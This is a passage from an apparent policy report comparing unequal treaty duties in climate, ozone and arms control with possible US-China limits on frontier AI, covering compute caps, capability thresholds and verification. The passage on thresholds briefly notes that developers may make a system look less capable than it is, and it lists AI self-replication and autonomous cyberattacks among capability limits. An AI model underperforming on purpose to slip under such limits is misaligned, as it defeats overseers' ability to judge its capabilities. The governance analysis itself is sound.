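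But many of the people who caused those emissions are dead. Stone considers an argument that avoids this problem because it is based on benefit instead of blame. People born in rich countries still profit from their ancestors' cheap, dirty growth, so they might owe something back, or owe compensation to countries that must now industrialize under tighter limits. However, people resent giving up what they have long treated as their own. Stone notes that the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes used this instinct to explain why long use of land can turn into ownership.

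A second ground is ability to pay, which requires no finding of fault. Cullet connects it to Aristotle's idea that justice treats unlike cases differently. He quotes a 1966 dissent by Judge Tanaka of the International Court of Justice, who wrote that treating unequal matters according to their inequality is "not only permitted but required". The United Nations already bases each member's contribution to its budget on what that member can afford.

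Stone asks why rich countries should help poor ones by exempting them from efficient environmental rules rather than by giving them more aid. Economists often argue that, within a country, taxes redistribute money more efficiently than regulations altered for that purpose. But no international body can tax, so Stone thinks the case for combining redistribution and environmental protection in a treaty remains open. Cullet replies that international law must also seem legitimate to most of the world's countries and people, and that formal equality between very unequal states does not achieve this.

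The need to develop is a separate claim, because it concerns what poor countries may do rather than what rich ones can afford. The philosopher Henry Shue distinguished emissions needed for subsistence from emissions for luxury. On this view, it is wrong to ask a farmer to give up cooking fuel so that someone else can keep a second car, whoever caused the problem. The argument justifies growth up to a decent standard of living, so it weakens as a country gets richer. Its legal basis is also weak. The United Nations declared a right to development in 1986, but according to Cullet, governments have never agreed on its status or content.

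The last ground is consent. In *International Paretianism*, Posner and Weisbach argue that a treaty should leave no member worse off and should not try to right past wrongs or redistribute wealth. On this view, unequal duties are acceptable if every state gains. Ozone protection fits this account well. A thinner ozone layer endangers mainly light-skinned people at high latitudes, so, as Stone observes, the more vulnerable countries had to pay the less vulnerable ones. Fault also supported this arrangement, since rich countries had used most of the chemicals.

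Bargaining is weak as a moral argument because it favors whoever can most easily walk away. Stone points out that the Nash solution may give a poor country less than half of the gains, because an extra dollar matters more to it and makes it keener to settle. Even if that correctly predicts the country's share, it doesn't show that the country deserves no more. *Treaty Norms and Climate Change Mitigation* (2009) argues from consent instead. It argues that governments accepted norms of equity when they joined the climate convention, so any legitimate later treaty must put much heavier burdens on industrialized countries.

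These grounds can favor different countries. Russia has a long history of heavy emissions but is less wealthy than western Europe, while Singapore is wealthy but has a short history of emissions. A treaty that bases duties on both past damage and wealth without ranking them therefore doesn't settle how much such countries should do.

### The American refusal to admit liability

The United States signed the Rio Declaration, but it read Principle 7 as describing a special leadership role for developed countries, based on their wealth, technical skill and experience. In a written statement, it said the principle did not imply that the United States accepted any international obligation or liability, or that it reduced the responsibilities of developing countries.

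The distinction matters because a state that admits fault may face claims for compensation, which would depend on the damage rather than on what the state had agreed to pay. A state that acts because it is rich can more easily choose the amount. Cullet reports that developed countries generally have not accepted that the principle covers past emissions, although the International Court of Justice read it as covering them in 2025.

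Governments could therefore agree to the same wording for different reasons. Stone cites a complaint by Susan Biniaz, a lawyer at the US State Department, that the idea is "over-argued" and makes negotiators lazy. Her complaint has some merit, since a delegate can cite the principle without explaining why a particular country should do a particular amount.

### The case for equal duties

The legal argument for equal duties begins with sovereign equality. No state has authority over another, so none can assign another to a lower class without its consent. Unequal duties are still possible if every state accepts them, but equality is the default, and whoever wants an exception must justify it.

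Reciprocity is a more practical reason for giving two states the same duty. Each can judge the other's performance by its own and respond to a breach by suspending the same obligation. This is harder if one state limits its missiles and the other opens its laboratories.

Equal rules are also simpler, and they give states less reason to delay or misrepresent themselves. The economist Timothy Swanson, whose work Stone discusses, would allow differentiation only if countries could not change the criterion to get a lighter duty. Latitude meets this condition, and Swanson also accepts level of development, because no government would keep its people poor to improve its position in later talks. But negotiators must then decide which countries count as developed. In 2001 Armenia and several other countries had to ask the climate convention's members what "developing country" meant for them. A criterion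 based on current weapons stockpiles would be worse, because a state could build more weapons before the talks began.

However, equal wording does not stop strong states from getting their way. In a study of trade talks that Stone cites, Richard Steinberg asked why the United States and the European Union support rules that give every member a veto. He answered that these formally equal rules had not prevented the two powers from imposing their will on weaker members.

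Courts also make some allowance for differences between states. When the International Court of Justice draws maritime boundaries, it considers geography but refuses to consider wealth, because wealth can change. A treaty can handle changing facts better than a court because it can set a date or a threshold for revising the duties.

### Critics who would accept temporary differences

Many critics accept lighter duties for a time, provided that all parties eventually return to the same rules. Rajamani, who defends differential treatment, set similar limits in a 2006 book. In her view, such treatment should not defeat the treaty's purpose, should respond to real differences between countries, and should end when those differences disappear.

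Cullet agrees in principle but argues that the time has not come. He cites World Bank estimates that developing countries' share of world output rose only from 30 percent in 1974 to 32 percent four decades later. On the United Nations' human development index, which combines income, health and education, the least developed group rose from 0.315 in 1980 to 0.505 in 2014, while the most developed rose from 0.773 to 0.896. The gap between them narrowed from 0.46 to 0.39 but remained large. Group averages are also a poor guide to China, the country most of these critics have in mind.

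Cullet concedes more to the critics on targeting. China and Malawi have little in common, he writes, and Fiji had the same development ranking as China although rising seas threaten Fiji far more. He would sort countries by vulnerability and environmental impact instead of income. He also wants each country's duty set under an agreed international framework, because he thinks the Paris Agreement lets countries set their own out of self-interest. But he doubts that numbers can fully capture poverty or environmental damage, so his assessments would require judgment, and governments would probably fight over who made it.

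Another complaint is that lighter duties weaken the treaty. Cullet answers that we should compare such a treaty with no agreement, not with an ideal one that poor countries would never have joined. That is a good reply when those countries needed lighter duties in order to join. But he goes too far in saying that differentiation cannot harm a treaty's content because the final consensus depends on it. A country may have been willing to sign with a heavier duty than it received, and the treaty then achieves less than it could have.

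The legal scholar Yoshiro Matsui worried that double standards would attract companies to countries with weak rules, and gave the 1984 Bhopal gas disaster in India as an example. Cullet notes that Bhopal happened before environmental treaties adopted differential treatment. But he accepts that Union Carbide had weaker safety measures there than at a similar plant in West Virginia, so the incentive Matsui described existed before any treaty could have created it.

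### The memory of the "unequal treaties" in China

In China, the phrase "unequal treaties" refers to agreements that foreign powers imposed on the country from 1842 onward. The Treaty of Nanjing, which ended the First Opium War, gave Britain Hong Kong Island, access to five ports and 21 million silver dollars. Later treaties kept China's import tariffs at about 5 percent and exempted foreigners from Chinese courts. China received no matching privileges abroad. The United States obtained its exemption from Chinese courts in 1844 and gave it up only in 1943.

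The phrase became common in the 1920s, when Nationalists and Communists both campaigned against the treaties. It remains part of the official account of a "century of humiliation" that ended with the Communist victory in 1949. In 1954 the new government included "equality and mutual benefit" among the five principles of its foreign policy.

The complaint was about more than the difference in duties. Foreign governments had obtained the treaties by force or the threat of it, the privileges ran in one direction, and China could not end the treaties on its own. China has since defended unequal duties on climate and nuclear weapons, where it wants others to do more, and it belongs to the privileged class under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its government could therefore easily present a lighter Chinese duty at home as justice if it made up for what others did earlier, whereas a lower ceiling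 for China, proposed by the United States, would look much more like the old treaties.

The memory of the treaty system probably also affects the form of an agreement. Under that system, foreigners ran the customs service that collected China's tariffs, and an Irishman, Robert Hart, headed it for nearly fifty years. So foreign officials with special powers on Chinese soil are easy to attack politically. But China accepts international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspection rules are the same for every member.

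This account is inferred from China's history and diplomacy, not from measurements of public opinion. Officials can also invoke past humiliation when they have other reasons to refuse. The sensitivity is not unique to China. Japan regained full control of its tariffs only in 1911, eleven years before it accepted the Washington naval ratio.

### Principles and national interest in surveys

For *A Fair Share* (2010), Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues surveyed 909 Americans and 1,264 residents of four Chinese cities in late 2009. They asked people to suppose that the world had agreed to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 60 percent, and to choose between pairs of rules for sharing the cost. Each option also had a price for the respondent's household. They used these choices to estimate how much more a household would pay per year for one rule than for another.

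The table gives those values in US dollars, adjusted for prices and relative to the average of the four rules. The cost shares are for groups of countries, one including the United States and Canada and the other including China and South Africa.

| Countries pay according to | US group's share of cost | China group's share of cost | Value to Americans | Value to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past emissions | 67% | 18% | −$9 | +$141 |
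| Emissions above an equal amount per person | 55% | 38% | −$22 | −$78 |
| Income | 47% | 29% | +$9 | +$90 |
| Current emissions | 42% | 40% | +$22 | −$154 |

The Chinese ranking follows national cost exactly. The American ranking does too, except that Americans put the equal right to emit last even though the rule on past emissions would have cost them more. Education did not reduce the bias. Americans with a university degree valued the current-emissions rule at $34 and other Americans at $16. Republicans valued it at $39 and Democrats at $17.

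Chinese respondents also cared much more about which rule was chosen. They valued their favorite rule at $295 a year more than their least favorite, a difference nearly three times what they would pay for the emissions cut itself. For Americans the difference was $44, while they would pay about $340 for the cut. The money was hypothetical, and Carlsson and colleagues suspected that some Chinese respondents did not believe the government could collect it. The Chinese sample was also entirely urban. The ranking of the rules is therefore more reliable than the dollar amounts.

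American and Chinese respondents both ranked ability to pay, measured by income, second. Switching to it from their favorite rule would cost Americans about $12 of value and Chinese respondents about $51, compared with $31 and $295 for accepting the other side's favorite. Ability to pay therefore looks like the most promising compromise of the four rules, though it favors China more than the Americans' preferred rule does.

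Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues (2011), in *Behind the veil of ignorance*, tested whether such differences come from culture or self-interest. They asked 332 American students in Pittsburgh and 292 Chinese students in Beijing to divide a cost between two parties, one richer and the other growing faster. Some students read that the parties were the United States and China and that the cost was for cutting emissions. Others read about "Country A" and "Country B" sharing the cost of a dam, or two farmers sharing the cost of diverting a stream. The incomes and growth rates were the same in every version.

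| Version | Poorer party's fair share, according to Americans | According to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 41.7% | 26.3% |
| Country A and Country B | 33.9% | 33.6% |
| Two farmers | 37.9% | 34.8% |

When the countries had their real names, the two groups differed by 15 percentage points, or about 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect. Without the names, the difference almost disappeared. Among Americans judging the real countries, those who were very patriotic assigned China about 13 points more of the cost than others did.

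The result suggests that Americans and Chinese share some basic ideas about how wealth should affect a fair division of burdens. But in the disguised versions nobody had caused the flood, so the students did not have to decide whether past emissions matter, which is the main point on which their governments disagree. The experiment therefore leaves open whether they could agree about blame.

People may be sincere about the principles they choose. Kriss and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants filled in questionnaires and then divided the pay with someone else. Those who had worked twice as long and completed twice as many questionnaires as the other person kept two-thirds of the money, in proportion to their work. Those who had done half as much divided the money equally. Similarly, a survey of people involved in climate policy found that they tended to prefer the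 fairness criteria that suited their side, and suspected others of self-interest more readily than themselves.

Fairness still affects support when people compare whole treaties. *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve 2012) reports a large conjoint experiment in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Respondents chose between agreements that differed in several features at once, which let the researchers estimate the effect of each feature. In the published version, *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*, support was higher for agreements that cost less, included more countries, had a small penalty for missing targets, and divided costs by a well-known fairness principle. Better design raised American support from 29 to 47 percent, still short of a majority. All four countries are rich, so the experiment did not test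 whether rich and poor publics would accept the same division of costs.

*Interests, Norms, and Support for the Provision of Global Public Goods* (Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve, 2017) found that both social norms and the costs facing a person's own industry help explain support for climate policy. Some later survey experiments find that the public will back costly action at home whatever other countries do, while others find more support when other countries also act.

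People seem to back principles, but they are drawn to the ones that favor their own country. Experiments with paid participants in the United States and China suggest why this matters for cooperation. When earlier growth had worsened a shared problem and left players unequal, the advantaged players became more generous, but the disadvantaged players reduced their cooperation by more than the advantaged players increased theirs, so total cooperation fell.

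### Four testable conditions for acceptance

These surveys and the treaty record suggest four conditions that could make unequal duties easier to accept. None of the surveys tested all four, and the treaties differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of each condition.

The first condition is a stated criterion, preferably one the parties choose before they know exactly what it will require of them. If Kriss and colleagues are right, people on both sides should choose similar rules when the countries are unnamed. A researcher could then reveal the names and see whether people keep their choices. If their choices divide by nationality again, a criterion will help negotiators less than the results with unnamed countries suggest. The criterion should also be hard to manipulate, for the reason Swanson gives.

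Parties should also be able to move between classes. A promise that the lighter duty will increase once a country reaches a set level of income or capability would probably raise support in the country with the heavier duty. It may lower support in the country with the lighter duty, so a test has to measure support in both. The criterion also affects how soon a country can change class, since its income changes much faster than its share of past emissions.

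Each side should get something in return for its duty, and the benefit should last as long as the duty. The Washington Naval Treaty's freeze on Pacific bases met that test, but the American lead in warheads under SALT I did not. The public may also need to see the benefit clearly. Surveys could test this by describing the same duty with an obvious benefit, an obscure one or none. If support was the same in all three cases, the more likely obstacle would be resentment of the unequal number itself.

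An end date is the most doubtful of the four. The Montreal Protocol's deadlines brought every party under the same rule, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted without a date for ending its division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. An end date may therefore do more to make a treaty seem justified than to keep states in it. It could even put off states with lighter duties, since they would be agreeing in advance to lose their advantage.

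## Forms that unequal American and Chinese AI duties could take

The United States leads China in frontier AI, but its lead is much larger in computing power than in model quality. A treaty could limit either, and that choice strongly affects which country gives up more.

### The gap in models and in computing power

The best American models are closed, meaning that customers use them over the internet while the company keeps the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Most recent measurements compare open models with closed ones, which is a reasonable proxy for comparing China with the United States.

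*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the leading open-weight model on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, with the first closed model to match its benchmark score. The American company Anthropic had released that closed model 93 days earlier, a gap of about three months. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability. The gap was longer in cybersecurity. In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models from six to seven months before.

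The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 benchmarks, put it at 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones. None of these figures includes unreleased models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the real American lead could be longer.

The lead in computing power, or compute, is much bigger. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, estimated in April that the United States had between 9 and 12 times as much AI compute as China, weighting each chip by its performance. Other estimates are lower. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* gives a ratio of roughly seven in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has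 gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, also a ratio of about seven. China's share of the world total rises to about 18 percent if chips are counted without weighting, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, because China relies more on weaker chips.

Each country also controls something that the other cares about. American companies design the most powerful chips, and the American government decides which of them China may buy. China makes its own chips, but Phillips-Robins and Tan calculate that the H200, an American chip that is no longer among the most advanced, has about 32 percent more processing power than the best Chinese one. Chinese companies decide whether the strongest open-weight models become available to everyone, including criminals.

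### How equal rules would fall on each country

An identical rule could restrict American companies before Chinese ones. If both countries promised not to build anything more capable than today's best American model, American companies would have to stop at once, but Chinese companies could carry on for about three to seven months, or longer if the ceiling reflected unreleased American models. After that, the rule would bind both equally, and the American lead would be gone.

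Other equal rules would burden China more. A ban on releasing the weights of powerful models would mainly affect Chinese companies, because the leading American companies already keep their weights private.

Equal wording can be misleading when a treaty limits compute. In the table, the United States starts with 10 units of compute and China with 1. The last column compares the leading company in each country. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the national ratio at 9 to 1 but estimates that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, presumably because more companies share the American total. The column assumes that each leading company's share of its country's compute stays the same under a treaty.

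| Agreement | United States | China | National ratio | Ratio between leading labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Common cap of 3 | 3 (down 70%) | Up to 3 (may triple) | 1 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 |
| Both halve | 5 (down 50%) | 0.5 (down 50%) | 10 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Caps of 5 and 3 | 5 (down 50%) | Up to 3 (may triple) | 1.7 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Caps of 5 and 1 | 5 (down 50%) | 1 (no change) | 5 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |

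The common cap treats both countries alike but is the harshest deal for the United States. Equal percentage cuts keep the tenfold American lead and take half of China's already small supply of compute. Caps of 5 for the United States and 3 for China would halve American compute and let China triple its own, even though the American cap is higher. If China used its whole allowance, its leading lab could end up with more compute than any American one.

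A cap that lets China triple its compute could still constrain it soon. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If both countries' stocks grew that fast, China would reach its cap of 3 units in about eleven months. After two years without a treaty, the United States would have 109 units and China 11. Caps of 5 and 3 would hold the United States 95 percent below that level and China 72 percent below. China's stock would probably grow more slowly while export controls last, so its cap would take longer to bind.

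The effect of a cap also depends on which uses of compute it covers. A limit on all compute would restrict the chips that serve hospitals and offices as well as those that build new models. A limit on research alone would be a much smaller burden on the United States. In Parrack's example, China devotes half of its one unit of compute to research. If the United States matched that amount, it would still have 8.5 of its 9 units for other uses, 17 times as much as China. But the same chips can do both jobs, so an inspector has to know what they are running as well as how many there are.

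### A draft treaty with the same limits for everyone

The most detailed proposal for a treaty of this kind mostly avoids differentiated duties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building AI that is far better than humans at all mental work until researchers know how to do it safely. They measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

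- The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.
- Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify.

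These limits are low and apply equally to every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and the American model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the limits would have prohibited both. A ceiling at today's American level would not constrain China for some months, but this draft would stop large training runs in both countries on the same day.

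The effects would still be unequal. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. They accept it because they think racing is more dangerous, and because a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. But the United States would keep an advantage in using existing AI, which the plan allows, because a country with ten times as many chips can run far more copies of it.

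The draft gives countries different roles in governing the agreement. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that runs it, and the draft gives special support to their own efforts to check compliance. Other countries could join the council later if they had enough power or influence over AI development. To bring reluctant countries into the treaty itself, the coalition would offer security and access to AI infrastructure, or use sanctions. The draft treats the two rivals as equals and gives them privileges over everyone else, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for its five nuclear powers.

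That choice makes the treaty easier to change, because fewer governments have to agree. It also doesn't address the main inequality between the two rivals. If the United States wanted something in return for its lead, or China wanted a guarantee about American chips, the negotiators would have to add it.

### Staggered start dates

Later deadlines worked well for ozone, where ten more years of using CFCs gave a country no lasting power over the others. A grace period could do real damage in AI, because a country that kept improving its models for one more year might take the lead. If American companies froze their models today and the ceiling applied to China only after twelve months, a China that started three months behind and advanced at the recent American pace would end up nine months ahead.

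So the ceiling itself should probably take effect on the same day for both countries. China is further from the ceiling, so it already has more time before reaching it.

Different start dates would be safer for the duties that accompany the ceiling than for the ceiling itself. For example, American companies might have to report large training runs and admit inspectors from 2028, and Chinese companies from 2029. The United States would accept a year of one-sided openness in exchange for a binding date from China. This would be easy to check, since companies either admit inspectors on the agreed day or do not.

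The arrangement is weakest at the end of the year, when China would have seen American reports and could still refuse to open its own facilities. The United States could protect itself by holding back the more sensitive information until China began reporting. But it would then be giving up less, and China might reasonably want to concede less in return.

### Trading different duties

The two countries could also exchange different kinds of duties, each offering something it controls. The United States might allow more chip sales, and China might admit inspectors to its largest data centers or stop its companies from releasing the weights of models above an agreed level of ability.

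A limit on releasing weights would protect both countries from third parties. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3, without human help, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked them out from security fixes that had not yet reached users. A limit on releases would do little about military competition, however, because a Chinese company could still use such a model itself.

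Some of these promises are easy to check. Anyone can see when a company publishes a model, and the United States can count the chips it approves for sale. Inspections are harder because China would have to disclose where its large data centers are and what they do.

Neither side could take back what it had given. Chips last for years, and Phillips-Robins and Tan think that DeepSeek trained its 2025 models partly on American chips that China had imported before updated controls took effect in 2023. Published weights are even harder to withdraw, since anyone may have copied them. The parties could limit the risk by trading in small installments, as the Multilateral Fund did when it released a year's money only after China had met that year's target.

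The United States could instead rent China compute by the hour in US-controlled data centers and cut off access if China broke its promise. But China would be relying on a rival's goodwill, and it would probably value rented compute much less than its own chips.

American export policy also affects what the United States can offer China in a treaty. Rules issued in January 2026 would let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200 chips as buyers in the United States, which Phillips-Robins and Tan say could mean as many as 2 million. China has no reason to make concessions for chips that American companies already have permission to sell. To use chips in a bargain, the United States would have to restrict them first or offer better ones.

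Sharing benefits is a smaller concession. American companies could give Chinese hospitals and researchers access to their best models, and could withdraw it later. But a developer can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Parrack counts distillation among the ways China could wipe out much or all of the American lead. Access would therefore be worth more to China than the medical benefits alone, and the United States would give up more by granting it.

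### Compute ratios

A treaty could fix the ratio between the two countries' compute, as the Washington treaty did for battleships. Phillips-Robins and Tan describe a one-sided version that the American congressman John Moolenaar has proposed. The United States would allow chip exports to China only while American data centers had at least ten times as much compute as Chinese ones. Phillips-Robins and Tan would accept a ratio of about 8 or 9 to 1.

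In a treaty version, China would promise to stay within the ratio, and the United States would promise to keep selling it chips as long as it did. This would give China a reliable supply and the United States a guaranteed lead. Slowing AI development would also require a limit on total compute, because both countries could multiply their compute by ten and still comply with the ratio.

Checking a ratio requires counting chips in both countries. Almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, which makes imports easier to count. China's own production is much less certain. For 2025, the American government estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 of its AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Nobody knows exactly how many chips smugglers bring in or how long each chip lasts.

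These uncertainties could make it impossible to tell whether China was complying with a limit of 10 to 1. If American compute is 10 units, a ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 means that China has between 0.83 and 1.11 units, which is anywhere from 17 percent under its limit to 11 percent over it. The treaty would need a margin of error wide enough to cover honest mistakes, and a government could use that margin to cheat. The treaty would also need a rule for who owns the compute when a Chinese company rents chips in a third country.

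A more basic weakness of a compute ratio is that compute is only loosely tied to how capable a country's models are. The United States has about ten times as much compute as China, yet its published models are only a few months ahead. A ratio that guaranteed the American lead in chips would not guarantee a lead in models, and a lower ratio might not let China catch up. Compute probably affects how much AI each country can use more than how good its best model is.

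### Thresholds that bind whoever crosses them

Under a threshold, any developer in any country whose model reached a certain level would have to stop, or meet certain conditions before going further. The United States would reach most thresholds first, and China's duty would start when it got there too. Because China would have accepted that later duty in advance, this would avoid the fight that paralyzed Kyoto over when developing countries should take on binding duties. In effect, the United States would give up some of its lead in return for China's promise to stop at the same point.

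Finke gives three examples of possible thresholds: an AI system's ability to copy itself without help, to do a large share of the mental work people do today, and to carry out cyberattacks of a given difficulty on its own. He thinks such limits could work in principle. But nobody has yet defined these abilities in a way that holds up when a developer wants its system to look less capable, and governments may disagree about which ones are too valuable to restrict.

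OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal for companies on November 30, 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had earlier suggested a way to measure progress. As Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, labs could each adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss. A lab would not cross a limit until its own ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

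A treaty could set the same limits for both countries but let each move past them at its own time. If American labs were better at monitoring their models, they could move on while Chinese labs waited, which would let the United States keep some of its lead by being more careful. China could do the same without asking for permission. The obvious problem is certification, since each government would suspect the other of approving its own companies too easily.

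#### Measuring how capable a model is

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that come next. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, which is easier to picture. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words.

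Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is useful for research because it helps forecast how strong a model will be, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and write code. Developers could easily game it. A limit on loss would also push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover.

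The loss depends on the text that the model has to predict, so two rival governments would also need a common test that neither country's developers had seen. They would have to agree on its language, because a mostly English test would make a model trained mainly on Chinese look weaker than it is and so give it more room below the limit.

Other measures need more access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Outsiders cannot measure any of these from a published model. Testing unreleased models also requires more access, and without such tests a ceiling would limit only the models that companies choose to show.

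An American example suggests how hard it would be to verify compliance across a border. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, gives overall conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR saw the evidence it found most informative, but Anthropic removed most of that evidence from the report because it could help other developers. A treaty could likewise let a neutral inspector see everything and tell the two governments only whether a lab had complied. But METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a government might reject an uncertain verdict if it could not see the evidence behind it.

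A threshold also lets a country that has not reached it sign without changing anything, and then leave as it gets close. By then, the United States would have gone months without advancing its AI. To keep China from leaving, the treaty would have to give it benefits that it would lose by doing so, which is a reason to combine a threshold with a trade in chips or access.

### Raising the limits

Limits that made sense at first could become too strict as safety research improves. Finke's main proposal is a cap on training compute that rises in steps when the parties meet agreed conditions. He judges possible conditions by whether they track the real danger, whether everyone can tell that they have been met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully.

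Finke assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, and in that case he ranks tracking the danger first, governments' freedom second and ease of checking third. He adds that a larger gap would allow a still more accurate condition, with less weight on ease of checking and precedent, if the leading country cares most about risk. His reasoning is brief but makes sense. A country with a long lead can wait for the right condition, even if experts argue about whether the parties have met it, but a country with a rival close behind will want a condition that nobody can dispute. If the gap is nearer to three months, as Raschka's figures suggest, ease of checking should probably count for more than it does in Finke's ranking.

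Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose the conditions. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because no one has expanded a frontier data center in less time, so the parties would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty tried to catch up.

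Both periods are long for two close rivals. Four months is about the whole gap between their published models. If the world's compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would multiply almost 400 times in five years, while the cap on training runs kept most of that capacity out of training. When the cap rose or expired, the country with more chips could expand its training runs first. A common increase would therefore tend to favor the United States, whereas a common ceiling at the start favors China. The parties could offset this by raising China's cap a step earlier, or by agreeing on chip stocks before the first increase.

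### Why a list of countries could date within months

The simplest way to assign unequal duties would be to name both countries in the treaty and give the United States the heavier duty. Such a list can become outdated, as Kyoto's did, and AI changes much faster than emissions do.

Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing company Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55 in late October 2026, behind only one American model, which scored 58. According to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the company expected the release of the model's weights to shrink the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. By December 4 the model was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anthropic had released a stronger model in between, though changes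 to the index may explain some of the difference. Treaty duties based on the October gap would have relied on outdated figures six weeks later.

Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in cyberattack skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

A list by country would also misclassify companies. On December 3 the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 on the index that Raschka used, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. If all American developers had the heavier duty, Amazon would face stricter rules than Moonshot for a weaker model.

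The compute gap is steadier. The American share of new AI compute was 78 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 72 percent for the whole period since 2022. A treaty could therefore assign chip duties to named countries, with a review every year or two, and use thresholds for duties that depend on what a model can do.

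## Whether Washington and Beijing would accept unequal AI duties

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI, to set up a channel for serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these commitments limits AI development or gives the two countries different duties. Any judgment about whether they would accept such duties rests on what each has said about limits in general and what each government could defend at home.

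### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, with modest results according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was still the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared, before the September 2026 summit. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed.

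Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume talks. In early September, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own list of results afterward.

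The two lists match closely on AI. The seventh of the eight points in the Chinese list, published in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), sets up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. A White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), announces both. But the White House also reported that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese list and its English version, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), use the ordinary term for AI. The name could matter later, because a limit on "super intelligence" might cover only systems that nobody has built yet.

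Neither government defined what counts as an incident. According to Stan, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which events would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC afterward that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained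 how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

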